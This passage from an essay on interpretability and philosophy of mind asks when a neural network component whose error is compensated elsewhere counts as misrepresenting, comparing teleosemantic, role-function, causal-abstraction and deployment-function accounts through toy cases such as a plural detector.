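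Mendelovici argues against teleosemantics by supposing that a state falsely represents property P but reliably tracks another property, Q. Tracking Q is useful now, so it was probably useful to the creature's ancestors. But then Q explains why the state exists, so according to teleosemantics the state represents Q and is true. The theory can allow such a state to be false if the environment has recently changed, but not if the state has been false and useful for many generations. She thinks the problem is that these theories allow a representation to be false only when something else has also gone wrong.

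In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, Artiga (2014) replies that the theory can handle most regular errors. Cockroaches run when fine hairs on their bodies detect fast-moving air. The state that makes them run means that a predator is near, although usually there isn't one. A toad raised in a laboratory may spend its life misrepresenting food pellets as flies. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle surrounded by large circles looks smaller than an equal circle surrounded by small ones. The error occurs every time, but the mechanism exists because it usually gets sizes right. Artiga adds that apparently only one visual pathway gets the size wrong, while another gets it right. If so, the two pathways give conflicting results, like the detectors in Case A.

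Artiga concedes that teleosemantics rules out one kind of case, in which a state stays false for long enough for selection to act and its success depends on a property it doesn't represent. He thinks this is harmless because it only restates the theory. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, answers that even an immediate consequence of a theory can be unacceptable. For example, a theory on which whatever she imagines is true would immediately imply that she can predict the future by imagining it. She also tightens her definition to require that every use of the state to ascribe the property be false, which excludes the cockroach example.

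Mendelovici is right that restating a theory doesn't defend it. But she also needs evidence that a useful state is false and not simply true of something else. Her best example is heaviness. People can recognise a dictionary in the dark by how heavy it feels, and may then wrongly infer that it would be hard to lift on the Moon. One explanation is that the feeling represents heaviness as a property of the book alone, but tracks a relation between the book and the Earth. The mistaken inference is the evidence for this. The equivalent evidence in Case B would be a second consumer that uses the detector's output without subtracting 2, and so treats every noun as plural. Without such a consumer, nothing in the network's behaviour supports calling the detector's +1 false.

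Mendelovici borrows an example from Millikan of a correction that begins by accident. A chameleon fails to match its surroundings, and a passer-by takes pity on it and moves it to a surface it does match. The chameleon ends up hidden, but only by luck. If passers-by did this regularly, selection would start to favour the conspicuous colour, and inducing pity would become part of how the mechanism normally works. So, as long as selection continues, a mistake that is regularly corrected tends to stop being a mistake. But selection has stopped in a language model whose weights no longer change. If a change in what users write makes two components cancel in a new way, that cancellation may recur for years without changing what either component's output means.

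### Harding's three criteria

Most of these philosophers had animals in mind. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding turns their requirements into tests for language models, using Nicholas Shea's theory as a guide. Shea begins with task functions, which are outcomes that some process has stabilised and that a system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. The stabilising process can be natural selection, learning, or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival. An internal state represents a condition if its relation to that condition helps to explain how the system achieves the outcome. Shea doesn't require a clean division into producers and consumers, which makes his theory easier to apply to networks whose parts are densely connected.

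Harding avoids some disputes about training by stipulating the task, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Harding then divides the network at some layer. The upstream part turns an input into a vector of activations, h, and the downstream part turns h into an output. Let Z be a property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. The activations represent Z if they meet the three criteria that Geiger and colleagues took from Harding.

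The first is information. A researcher trains a probe, a classifier that predicts Z from h, and tests it on new inputs. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

which is the uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a low loss guarantees that h carries information about Z.

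The second criterion is use, which Harding tests with an intervention called "ablate". It is more selective than ordinary ablation because it reduces only the information about Z. Since nobody can see directly how the downstream part decodes h, Harding uses probes as stand-ins. If g is a probe and a(h) is the altered vector, the intervention must satisfy

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in. In other words, each of them must become less certain about Z. Probes for all other properties must give nearly the same predictions as before, which Harding calls the control condition. If the output then gets worse in the expected way, the network uses the information. Suppose that after "the man with the children" a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Removing information about number should bring them closer to 50% each. If the model instead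 gave 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", this would not show that it had been using the information about number.

The third criterion is that the activations could misrepresent Z. The "modify" intervention moves every plausible probe's prediction towards a chosen answer q, so that

KL(q ‖ g(a(h))) < KL(q ‖ g(h)),

where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The control condition applies here too. "Correct" is the version of "modify" in which q is the truth. A state misrepresents Z if correcting it improves the output in the expected way. Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If that is the reason, moving the state towards "noun" should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. Copying in a state from another sentence, as an interchange intervention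 does, wouldn't be a safe substitute, since that state might misrepresent its own sentence.

### Correcting a state when the answer is already right

Harding calls a representation incorrect if, when used in the usual way, it leads the downstream part to process the input as though it had a property that it lacks. This "typically – though not always" makes performance worse. The definition therefore allows for compensated errors, such as when a later part treats "lens" as plural but the network still labels it singular. But the formal test requires the output to improve, and Harding recommends applying it to inputs on which the model fails, so it may miss some errors that the definition covers.

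The difference reflects two ways of thinking about representation that *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) finds across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. Some researchers ask whether a state carries useful information in a usable form, and can call it wrong when it doesn't serve its intended task. Others ask what the state causes, and identify misrepresentations by how they contribute to a failure. A compensated error can count as a misrepresentation for the first group but not for the second. The paper also describes misuse, in which the signal is good but a later part uses it badly. People who put on glasses that flip their view reach to the wrong side of things, though their visual system still carries information about where things are. The attempted repair in Case B also led to misuse, because the consumer kept subtracting 2.

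The result of the "correct" intervention in the four cases depends on how the researcher scores the output. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, correcting a state can't improve an answer that is already right, so the test detects no misrepresentation in any of the four cases. Cross-entropy loss also depends on the margin, so it can show an improvement. The table assumes, as before, that the total gives the margin, and that the probe reads only the detector.

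| Case | Probe's reading of "lens" | Change to the detector | Loss on "lens" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, outvoted | plural | +1 to −1 | falls from 0.31 to 0.05 |
| B, constant offset | singular | none needed | stays at 0.31 |
| C, flagged exception | plural | +1 to −1 | rises from 0.31 to 1.31 |
| D, chance cancellation | plural | +1 to −1 | falls from 0.31 to 0.05 |

With this measure, the test finds a misrepresentation in Cases A and D, though it doesn't distinguish a reliable majority from a lucky cancellation. It correctly finds none in Case B. The probe learns the detector's own code, in which +1 goes with singulars, so there is no error to correct.

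Harding's test is less satisfactory in Case C. Correcting the detector makes the answer wrong, so by this test the detector didn't misrepresent "lens". Someone who thinks it did can reply that the answer is wrong only because the consumer still allows for an error that is no longer there. This happens because the control condition requires the flag to stay on while the detector changes. A probe that reads the detector and the flag together can learn to classify "lens" as singular, which fits the view that the pair is a single accurate device. The test's result therefore depends on where the researcher draws the component's boundary.

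Scoring by loss also means that the test, taken literally, counts many accurate states as misrepresentations merely because a stronger signal would reduce the loss. Even in Case B, lowering the detector's output below +1 would make a typical probe more confident that "lens" is singular, and so reduce the loss. The obvious remedy is to require that the probes favour the wrong answer before the intervention, which seems to be what Harding has in mind.

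Harding also recognises that backup mechanisms might hide the effect of changing an early layer, and suggests checking each later layer in turn with the logit lens, which uses the network's final matrix to convert the residual stream at that point into a prediction. Suppose that in Case D the unrelated unit is in a later layer than the detector. Just after the detector, the prediction for "lens" is "plural", and correcting the detector changes it to "singular", so even someone who scores answers only as right or wrong can see the error. But in Case B the prediction is also "plural" until the consumer subtracts 2, although the detector has made no error. To avoid wrongly reporting an error there, a researcher would have to fit the readout to the code in use at that layer.

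## The view that a component's function is its present role in the network

Many single-celled organisms have a contractile vacuole, a small sac that pumps out water to keep the cell from bursting in fresh water. Some marine species have the sac too, although excess water isn't a problem for them. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argues from such cases that what a part does is separate from why it is there. The sac almost certainly has the same origin in both groups, but removing excess water is its function only in fresh water, where this helps explain how the cell stays intact. Likewise, a network component's role function is what it now contributes to something the whole network can do, whatever its training history.

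### Contributing to what the whole can do

Cummins's simplest example is an assembly line. The line can make its product because each worker can do one task and the tasks come in the right order. A worker may have many other abilities, but the worker's function on the line is the ability we cite when we explain how the line makes the product. In general, a part x has the function of doing F in a system s, relative to an analysis of some capacity of s, if

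1. x is capable of doing F in s, and
2. the analysis adequately explains the capacity of s, partly by citing the fact that x can do F.

A part can have a function even if the system would work without it. Cummins makes this point against earlier philosophers who tried to define functions by necessity. Nobody needs their left kidney while the right one works, but the left one still has the function of removing waste from the blood. Networks contain similar cases. In Case A, where three detectors vote on whether a noun is plural, all three write −1 on "dog". If a researcher ablates one of them, the total changes from −3 to −2 and the answer is still "singular". So an ablation that leaves the answer unchanged is weak evidence that a component has no role.

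A function is also relative to the capacity that someone wants to explain. The heart is a pump in an account of circulation and a source of noise in an account of how doctors diagnose with a stethoscope. Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, accepts this and allows that parts have roles in heart disease as well as in health. One objection is that this view assigns functions too freely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives the example of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve. Cummins replies that talk of functions is useful only when the parts are simpler than the whole, differ from it in kind, and depend on their organisation to produce the result. He admits that this is a matter of degree.

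Craver tries to explain organisation by comparing the circulatory system with a glass of gin. The volume of the gin is the sum of the volumes of its parts, and stirring doesn't change it, whereas a heart and a kidney can't trade places. The detectors in Case A are rather like the gin, since their outputs add up and, on most words, any one could replace any other. Case C is more organised, because the unit that flags exceptions changes how the detector's output affects the answer. Since a transformer's residual stream is a sum, the most informative roles are probably those in which one component affects how another works, as when the S-inhibition heads steer the attention of the name-movers.

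Craver also distinguishes what a part does in isolation from what it does as part of a larger system. A heart can contract by itself, but it needs blood and vessels to circulate anything. Someone who calls the detector's +1 on "lens" an error in Case B has looked at the detector only in isolation, without the consumer that subtracts 2.

This view suits people who study a finished network. Craver's tests of a role include removing parts, adding them and substituting one for another, which resembles researchers' use of ablations and interchange interventions. If a network's random weights happened to match those of a trained network, its components would have exactly the same roles. The Brains Blog's *Teleological Functions* (2021) also counts it as an advantage that this definition of function leaves out selection history, which is typically unknown.

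### Whether a part can fail at its present role

The standard objection to the role view is that a part which contributes something different, or nothing, doesn't malfunction but simply has a different role or no role. This follows from condition 1, under which a part has a function only if it can perform it. On this view, a heart that can't pump doesn't have the function of pumping, so it isn't failing at anything. With its present weights, the errant detector in Case A can't write −1 on "lens", so it doesn't have the function of marking "lens" as singular. It may have the role of marking a final -s, which it does perfectly well.

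In Case D, an unrelated unit happens to write −2 on "lens" and so cancels the detector's mistake. On the selection view, it matters whether training preserved this effect. On the role view, the unit has a role in the network's capacity to classify "lens" correctly simply because it contributes to that capacity. The dirt in the pipe has a role for the same reason. Someone could object that this analysis is uninteresting, but it identifies the present causes correctly.

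The Brains Blog defends a rival account, in which functions are contributions to an organism's goals, partly because it allows for malfunction, as selectionist accounts do. Neander (2017) argues in *Functional analysis and the species design* that even when physiologists explain how a body works now, they rely on a notion of normal or proper function that Cummins's definition doesn't supply.

Craver replies that a broken part gets its function from parts of the same type. We can recognise a broken kidney by its place in the torso, its connections to the renal vein and artery, and what it is made of. Its function is then the role that kidneys generally, or preferably, play. This works well for kidneys because there are billions of them, but GPT-2 small has only one copy of each attention head. A researcher could instead compare a head's behaviour on different inputs and treat the unusual case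 as the failure. But this requires a description of what the component generally does. If the plural detector reads only the last letter, it can be described as generally marking plurals or as always marking a final -s, and "lens" is an exception only under the first description. Craver's word "preferably" would settle which description to use, but it brings in what somebody wants from the system.

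*Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* questions condition 1, or at least how people read it. A failing heart may be able to pump efficiently only with medication. It therefore still has the capacity to pump efficiently, though under more demanding conditions than a healthy heart, and the circulation as a whole needs the same help. On this account, a part malfunctions if it needs more help to perform its function than some privileged standard allows. This removes the contradiction between having a function and being unable to perform it. But the paper leaves open what sets the privileged standard, mentioning statistics, evolutionary history, designers' intentions and human attitudes. The role view can therefore allow for malfunction if it is combined with a standard from elsewhere.

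The account also fits compensated errors badly. A failing heart's condition matters because it impairs the whole circulation. In Case A, the network classifies "lens" correctly even though the errant detector itself is not corrected, so the detector's deficiency makes no difference to the capacity that gave it a role.

This view also faces a difficulty about what counts as a part. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues against Craver that if functions depend on a researcher's perspective, so do the levels of a mechanism. In Case C, one researcher may treat the detector and the unit that flags exceptions as two parts, and another may treat them as a single part one level up. If the argument is right, which division is correct depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

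### Judging a state by the predictions it leads to

The forum reader who objected to *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* proposes that a state is mistaken only if it leads to bad predictions, a standard that does not depend on history. On this proposal, a concept is only a label. If a "horse" neuron that is active for a cow at night leads an observer to expect brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, then "horse or cow at night" may be an accurate account of what the neuron means. By this standard, a state is not mistaken if the rest of the network fully compensates for it.

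Other comments on the dialogue also support this view. According to one, a cat detector in one layer may be imperfect while later circuitry catches its errors, so a fault in the detector doesn't show that the model as a whole has that fault. According to another, a network could recognise objects perfectly even if each of its parts responded to an odd mixture, such as horses, cows at night and submarines, as long as it had enough parts, suitably arranged. No part of such a network would have the job of responding only to horses, so none could fail at that job.

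The proposal excuses fewer errors than it seems to, because an error can make a prediction worse without making the answer wrong. In Cases A and D, the network chose the right answer, but correcting the detector would reduce the loss on "lens", so its +1 made the prediction worse. In Case C, the correction would increase the loss, so by this standard the +1 was not a mistake.

It also matters which predictions count. Suppose a navigator believes the harbour is to the east when it is to the west, but also reads the compass backwards. The ship reaches the harbour, yet the navigator is still wrong about where it is, since the same belief would have sent the ship the wrong way if the navigator had read the compass correctly. A defender of the proposal could therefore count a state as mistaken if it would lead to bad predictions in other circumstances. This keeps the link between error and prediction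 and allows for errors that cancel each other out, but it requires specifying which other circumstances are relevant.

### When a network carries out an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues offer a way to make this precise. They treat both a network and a proposed algorithm as causal models, that is, as sets of variables with a rule that fixes the value of each variable from the values of others. Anyone can run such a model forward from its inputs, or intervene on it by replacing a rule, for instance with a fixed value. Call the network L and the algorithm H. The algorithm correctly describes the network if, for every intervention i in a chosen set,

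τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L_i is the network after the intervention, and Run gives the values of all its variables. The function τ translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. To get the left side, a researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. To get the right side, the researcher translates the intervention first, makes it in the algorithm and runs that. The two results must agree. A railway diagram that met a similar requirement would show which journeys would remain possible if a line closed, as well as which are possible today.

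The translation may group several neurons together and ignore others. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, one variable of the algorithm corresponds to a pair of neurons and is 1 if they have equal values. Trained networks rarely correspond to an algorithm this simply. One that had learned a same-or-different task fitted the expected algorithm only after the researchers rotated a layer's activation space, which means they described its activity in new coordinates. Geiger and colleagues therefore say that a network implements an algorithm if the condition holds after a suitable translation. They suggest that a state's content can follow from its role, so that a state corresponding to the algorithm's variable for matching faces represents whether the faces match.

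### Two wrong comparisons and a right answer

Their same-or-different algorithm can have two errors that cancel. The input is a pair of shapes, each a diamond or a square, and a pair of faces, each smiling or frowning, so there are sixteen possible inputs. The variable B1 is 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they don't. B2 does the same for the faces. The answer C is "yes" if B1 = B2.

Suppose a network has two parts, N1 and N2, in the places of B1 and B2, and answers "yes" if their states are equal. Suppose both are inverted on every input, so that N1 = 1 − B1 and N2 = 1 − B2. Every answer is still right, because 1 − B1 equals 1 − B2 exactly when B1 equals B2. Interchange interventions don't reveal a fault either. If a researcher runs the network on input x but gives N1 its state from input y, the network compares 1 − B1(y) with 1 − B2(x). These are equal exactly when B1(y) = B2(x), which is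 the comparison the algorithm makes after the matching intervention. A translation that reads 0 as "match" satisfies the condition exactly, so the inversion is only a relabelling, like the detector's unusual code in Case B.

Now suppose that the two parts follow the algorithm on fifteen inputs and are inverted only on input x, which is two diamonds with two smiling faces. Both pairs in x match, so both parts should be in state 1, but both are in state 0. The answer is still "yes" because their states are equal. On input y, which is two squares with two frowning faces, both parts are correctly in state 1. The table compares the algorithm with the two networks.

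| Run | Algorithm | Inverted on every input | Inverted on x only |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, unaltered | yes | yes | yes |
| y, unaltered | yes | yes | yes |
| y, with N1's state from x | yes | yes | no |
| x, with N1's state from y | yes | yes | no |
| y, with both states from x | yes | yes | yes |

Moving N1's state alone reveals its error because the other error no longer offsets it, but moving both states together hides N1's error again.

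A researcher could still easily miss the error. There are 16 × 15 = 240 ways to move N1's state from one input to a different one. Thirty of them involve x, and in all thirty the network gives the opposite answer to the algorithm's. One swap in eight therefore reveals the error, and a researcher who tried ten independent random swaps would miss it about a quarter of the time. With n inputs, the share of swaps that reveal it is 2/n, or one in five hundred for a thousand inputs.

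For the two errors to occur only together, on a single input, each part must be sensitive to both the pair of shapes and the pair of faces. If N1 depended only on the shapes, it would be wrong about two diamonds whatever the faces were. N2 would offset that error if both faces were smiling, but the network would answer wrongly if both were frowning. Alternatively, the shapes and faces that cause the errors may appear only together in the tested inputs, in which case the compensation would fail on a new combination.

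### How a translation can remove an error

If N1's states mean the same thing on every input, the table shows that the second network contains errors and the first doesn't. But suppose a translation reads 1 as "match" on the fifteen ordinary inputs and 0 as "match" on x, for both parts. Then N1 and N2 are right on every input. The swaps also come out right, because moving the "match" state from x to y now means writing 1 in N1 instead of copying its 0. Under this translation, the second network implements the algorithm exactly and contains no error.

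This trick is an instance of a theorem by Sutter and colleagues (2025), which Geiger and colleagues discuss. According to the theorem, if any translation is allowed, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, given some conditions on the network's size and layers. The theorem applies only to networks that solve the task. If only N1 were inverted on x, the answer would be wrong, and no relabelling of the internal states could change that, so a free enough translation can remove only compensated errors.

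Most researchers would reject a translation that depends on the input as well as the network's state. They usually allow only linear translations, such as rotations, and Geiger and colleagues report that no pretrained large language model is known to need a non-linear one for a causal variable. Sutter and colleagues found elaborate translations very hard to discover in practice, even though they knew that these existed. Geiger and colleagues still accept even elaborate translations as cases of implementation, because they allow control of the network, but think they lack explanatory value. So whether a compensated state is an error depends partly on what makes an explanation good.

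### Preferring a simple model to an exact one

One can also describe the second network exactly, without changing the code, by adding an exception for x to the algorithm's rules for B1 and B2. The new model fits every run in the table, and according to it the parts work correctly. To say that they misrepresent x, one has to prefer the original algorithm even though it fits less well, as with the mismatched faces in Geiger and colleagues' own example. The simpler model in that example gets an answer wrong, whereas with a compensated error the simpler model predicts every answer of the unaltered network and is wrong only about internal states and interventions. Preferring it therefore sacrifices less accuracy.

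One of their reasons for preferring the simpler model, that a larger system may correct the network's mistakes, doesn't apply here, because a right answer prompts no correction. A comment on the forum dialogue has a similar idea, that a brain region malfunctions if later selection or learning will act against what it does, as when a friend points out the cow's horns. In this example, training can even push the other way. Write "match" as +1 and "mismatch" as −1, let n₁ and n₂ be the states of the two parts, and suppose that the margin in favour of "yes" is m = n₁n₂. Then

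∂m/∂n₁ = n₂.

On x both states are −1, so the margin is +1 and this derivative is −1. Lowering n₁ increases the margin, so gradient descent pushes n₁ further from the +1 that the simple algorithm requires. The same holds for n₂. Weights shared across inputs could still move both parts back towards the simple rule, but the gradient from the answer on x does not.

The rest of the network offsets N1's state, but that doesn't make it a larger system that treats the state as an error, because offsetting a state isn't the same as correcting it. In Case C, the unit that flags exceptions changes how the consumer reads the detector but leaves the detector as it was, and nothing else in that case moves the detector towards an ideal.

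Simplicity is a better criterion because it doesn't depend on the answer. An algorithm with one comparison for shapes and one for faces is shorter than the same algorithm with two exceptions that happen to fall on the same input. But simplicity supports calling the exceptions errors only while they are rare. If both parts were inverted on every input with a diamond on the left, the shorter description would probably be that the network uses one code for those inputs and another for the rest. If they were inverted on every input, the inversion would certainly be a relabelling. There is no obvious number of inputs, between one and sixteen, at which the inversions should count as a code rather than as errors.

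Simple models also remain useful for prediction when one component compensates for another. Geiger and colleagues point out that people rarely want to understand only the inputs they have already tested. A child who compares shapes and faces by the simple algorithm should also manage shapes and arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that locating an algorithm's variables inside a network helped to predict the network's behaviour on variants of a task, such as one with prices in another currency. For the second network, the simple algorithm predicts that N1 will be right about shapes on new inputs, and a researcher can check this from N1's states and from swaps even if the network's answers are all correct. A list of known exceptions doesn't help to predict what happens on new inputs unless the exceptions have something in common.

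The exceptions are still worth knowing. Suppose someone fine-tunes the network to answer only whether the shapes match, and it learns to read the answer from N1 without using N2. The network will then call two diamonds different whenever both faces are smiling. To predict this, a researcher needs to know the simple algorithm and where N1 departs from it. Calling these departures "errors" is useful because it marks where N1 will cause wrong answers once something new relies on it.

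That is a good practical reason to speak of errors, but it doesn't show that N1 ought to have been in another state. A planet that departs from the orbit predicted by a simple model hasn't made a mistake. N1 differs from the planet because the network uses N1's state to work out an answer, and that state would give the wrong answer if N2 were right. This standard is clear and doesn't require an actual wrong answer, but it depends on the assumption that N2 ought to follow the simple algorithm. Given N2 as it is, N1's state on x is the only one that gives the right answer, and the causal facts are the same with or without that assumption. Geiger and colleagues themselves think that to predict how a system will adapt to new tasks, researchers need to know how it learns as well as the causal roles of its components.

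## The view that the standard comes from what the system is for

The causal facts about a network may not settle what its parts ought to do, but with most machines we can also ask what people built them to do. An airliner can land safely on one engine after the other fails, but the failed engine has still malfunctioned. Engineers have well-established terms for this kind of failure, and the philosopher Iwan Williams has proposed a similar standard for the parts of trained networks.

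### Faults that never become failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the main terms. A system's function is what people intend it to do, and a specification describes that function. A failure occurs when the service that users receive departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. The paper notes that many errors never reach the part of the state that users can see.

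The same terms apply to a component, because it is also a system. If a disk returns the wrong data, the disk has failed, but the computer that contains it has only an error so far. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, describes the general pattern as a chain in which faults lead to errors, errors to failures, and failures to further faults. The chain stops before it reaches the user if the computer compensates for the error, for example by using a second copy of the data.

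Something counts as an error if it "may" lead to a failure. In Case A, where two detectors outvote a third that writes +1 on "lens", the +1 is an error because the network would answer wrongly if one of the other two also went wrong. In Case B, the consumer always subtracts 2, so the detector's +1 does no harm unless the consumer breaks. Someone therefore has to decide which mishaps to consider. Engineers record this decision in a specification, which Avizienis and colleagues require to state how often and how badly a system may fail, given certain classes of fault.

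A short program shows how software can hide an error. It takes a list of temperatures and decides whether to turn on the heating.

```
def heating_on(readings):
    total = sum(readings[1:])
    mean = total / len(readings)
    return mean < 18
```

The programmer wanted to average all the readings, but `readings[1:]` leaves out the first one. The table shows the effect on three lists.

| Readings | Total wanted | Total computed | Heating wanted | Heating computed |
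|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 22 | 42 | 42 | on | on |
| 20, 10, 12 | 42 | 22 | on | on |
| 30, 15, 15 | 60 | 30 | off | on |

Only the last list reveals the bug. On the other two, the program is coincidentally correct, meaning it runs the faulty line and still gives the right output. *How Detrimental is Coincidental Correctness to Defect Detection?* distinguishes a weak form, in which the program's state stays correct despite the fault, from a strong form, in which the state is wrong but the error doesn't reach the output. The first list shows the weak form, because the missing reading is 0. The second shows the strong form, because the total is wrong but the average is below 18 either way. Software testers also call the strong form failed error propagation, and it is the closest counterpart of a compensated error.

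*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs with Real Faults* (2020) measured how often errors are masked before they reach the output, using 386 real bugs from six projects. Masking was negligible in tests of single units of code but much more common in tests of whole programs. Other researchers have found many masked errors in single units too, so the contrast may be less sharp. Still, the study's advice to check intermediate steps when testing whole programs seems sensible for language models, since judging a model by its answers tests the whole program.

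Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is by introducing deliberate bugs. A tester makes a small change to a program, such as dropping the first reading from the sum, and checks whether the tests detect it. Strong mutation testing compares the final outputs of the original and altered programs, so the list 20, 10, 12 does not reveal the change. Weak mutation testing compares the programs' states just after the altered code, where the totals are 42 and 22, so the same list does reveal it. Neither method detects the change with the list 0, 20, 22, because both totals are 42.

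Both methods look for differences, and a difference doesn't show which program is wrong. Suppose the temperature sensor needs a minute to warm up, and the programmer wanted to leave out the first reading. Then the line that computes the total is correct, and the fault is in the next line, which should divide by one fewer. The readings 0, 20 and 22 should now give an average of 21, so the program turns on the heating by mistake for the one list where nothing had seemed wrong. The code hasn't changed, so we can't tell which line has the bug without knowing what the programmer wanted. But nobody wanted anything in particular from a given attention head. Developers choose a loss function and may describe at length how the finished model should behave, but they don't write a specification for each head.

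### Functions that nobody knew about

Philosophers disagree about what gives an artefact its function. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists several candidates: the intentions of designers, the practices and goals of users, the artefact's causal role in a larger system, and its history of selection and use. In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, Lynne Rudder Baker holds that an artefact ought to do what people intend it to do, and malfunctions if it fails to. She admits that she has no theory of where such standards come from, and takes them to be part of the world we live in.

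A chatbot can clearly malfunction by this standard, but it is less clear that one of its neurons can. Hurshman (2024), in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?*, considers the leading account based on design, the ICE theory of Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas. Roughly, the theory lets people ascribe a function to an artefact if they can justify believing that it has a certain capacity and that the planned way of using it works partly because of that capacity. Hurshman argues that nobody can ascribe functions this way to opaque machine-learning models, which come from automated optimisation and which even their developers often don't understand. The argument seems even stronger for components, since engineers can hardly intend an attention head to track plurals if they don't know it has anything to do with plurals.

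Williams answered this argument in a talk at the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (ESPP 2026). Etiological functions are those that come from a history, as selected functions do. Williams proposes an alternative, the deployment function, and defines it in two steps.

1. A system has the deployment function G if people design, deploy or use it to do G.
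2. A component has the deployment function F if it contributes to G by doing F.

If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is the chatbot's function, even if it was trained to predict the next token. If one of its components helps by carrying information about capital cities, then carrying that information is the component's function, even if no one has noticed the component.

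The main example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist cracking. The Romans did not know about the plates. Williams argues that forming them was still the minerals' function, because the builders wanted concrete that would survive in the sea and the plates helped it do so.

The builders' purpose sets a standard that the concrete can fail to meet even if the pier survives. Suppose the plates never form in one batch, but a sandbank happens to shelter the pier built from it, so the pier lasts as long as any other. Most people would still say, I think rightly, that something was wrong with the concrete, since the builders wanted it to withstand the open sea and it couldn't have. This is a reply to the objection that the minerals merely cause the durability, and that nothing follows about what they ought to do.

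Hurshman and Williams may both be right, because the ICE theory concerns when people can justifiably ascribe a function. A Roman builder had no grounds for ascribing a function to the minerals, but the minerals may still have had one. Interpretability researchers are also better placed than the Romans, since finding out what a head does could give them grounds for ascribing a function to it.

Williams claims that a part can fail at a deployment function, unlike a role function, because the part inherits its standard from the system. If a component has the function of carrying information about something and doesn't carry it, the component misrepresents that thing. Selected functions also allow for both kinds of failure, but Williams thinks they suit interpretability research less well, because training may have favoured something other than the tasks people now use a model for. If people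 use a chatbot to answer factual questions, a state in it that treats Sydney as the capital of Australia is wrong on Williams's view, whatever training favoured.

### What makes a contribution characteristic

On Williams's account, a component malfunctions when it fails to make its characteristic contribution to what the system is for, so it can malfunction even when the network answers correctly. The errant detector in Case A usually helps the network classify nouns. It doesn't help on "lens", although the users still get the answer they want. The account's verdicts therefore depend largely on what makes a contribution characteristic.

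The standard can't simply be whatever the component does most often. A smoke alarm is silent nearly all the time, but its job is to sound when there is smoke. The same rule also fails for a plural detector that reads only the last letter. Its job would then be to mark a final -s, so it would never count as failing.

The users' purpose seems more promising. They want to know whether a noun is plural, and its ending is useful to them only as a sign of number, which suggests that the detector's function is to mark plurals. But the Roman example suggests otherwise. The builders cared about seawater and not about plates, yet the function Williams gives the minerals is to form plates, because that is how they help. By the same reasoning, the detector's function is to mark a final -s, because that is how it helps, and it does so correctly on "lens". Williams could reply that a detector, unlike a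 mineral, helps by carrying information, and that the users need information about number. That reply is reasonable, but it relies on a view about which information matters as well as on the definition of a deployment function.

Case C, the flagged exception, is harder for the account. The network's answer on "lens" is right only if the detector writes +1, so anyone who wants correct answers has a reason to want the +1. If a part inherits its standard from the purpose of the whole, the detector did what it ought to do. To call the +1 a malfunction, we would have to judge it by a standard taken from the words on which the detector marks plurals correctly, even though meeting that standard on "lens" would make the network's answer wrong. Calling it a malfunction could also mislead whoever maintains the network. Hurshman argues in an earlier paper, *Artifacts and intervention* (2023), that ascribing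 functions has implications for how users should intervene when a technology has unwanted effects. Here the natural intervention would be to correct the detector, which would cause the network to answer incorrectly on "lens".

Perhaps we can infer the standard from what the compensation preserves. According to the forum post *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance*, an artefact's compensating mechanisms work to keep it connected to the same thing in the world, and the artefact is broken when it loses that connection. Nobody needs to have intended this. In Case C, however, the flag and the consumer keep the network's answer consistent with the noun's number while the detector's output stays at +1. This compensation is a reason to say that the network ought to track number, but not that the detector ought to do so by itself.

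The standard is much clearer when a network has identical copies, as when a company runs the same model on thousands of machines. If a storage fault alters the weights on one machine so that a head no longer copies names, the other machines show what that head contributes in the model the company meant to deploy. The head has malfunctioned, as the airliner's engine did, even if the rest of its network makes up for the loss. But this comparison can't show that the detector is wrong about "lens", because the detector writes the same +1 in every copy.

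### When people use the same network for something else

Whether an error is fully compensated can depend on what people do with the answer. If the total in Case A is the margin between the two answers, the network gives "singular" a probability of 73% on "lens". Correcting the detector that made the error would raise this to 95%. The error makes no difference to someone who reads only the answer. But suppose an editing program accepts any answer with a probability of at least 90% and sends the rest to a human editor. The error then makes an editor check a word the program could have handled, which is a small failure of the editing system even though the network's answer is right.

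A change of use can also change whether a component counts as malfunctioning. Suppose one component of a chatbot raises the score of "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, and another raises the score of "Canberra" by more. When people use the chatbot to answer factual questions, the first component is in error and the second compensates for it. A polling company then uses the same model, with the same weights, to predict how people who know little about Australia would answer. If most of them would say "Sydney", the first component now helps the model predict their answer and the second hinders it.

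On this view, whether a component malfunctions can depend on how the model is used, just as a knife that is too blunt for carving may be right for a small child. Only some claims about a component stay true when the use changes. A researcher can still say that the first component raises the score of "Sydney", but one who says that it gets the capital wrong has to add what the model is for.

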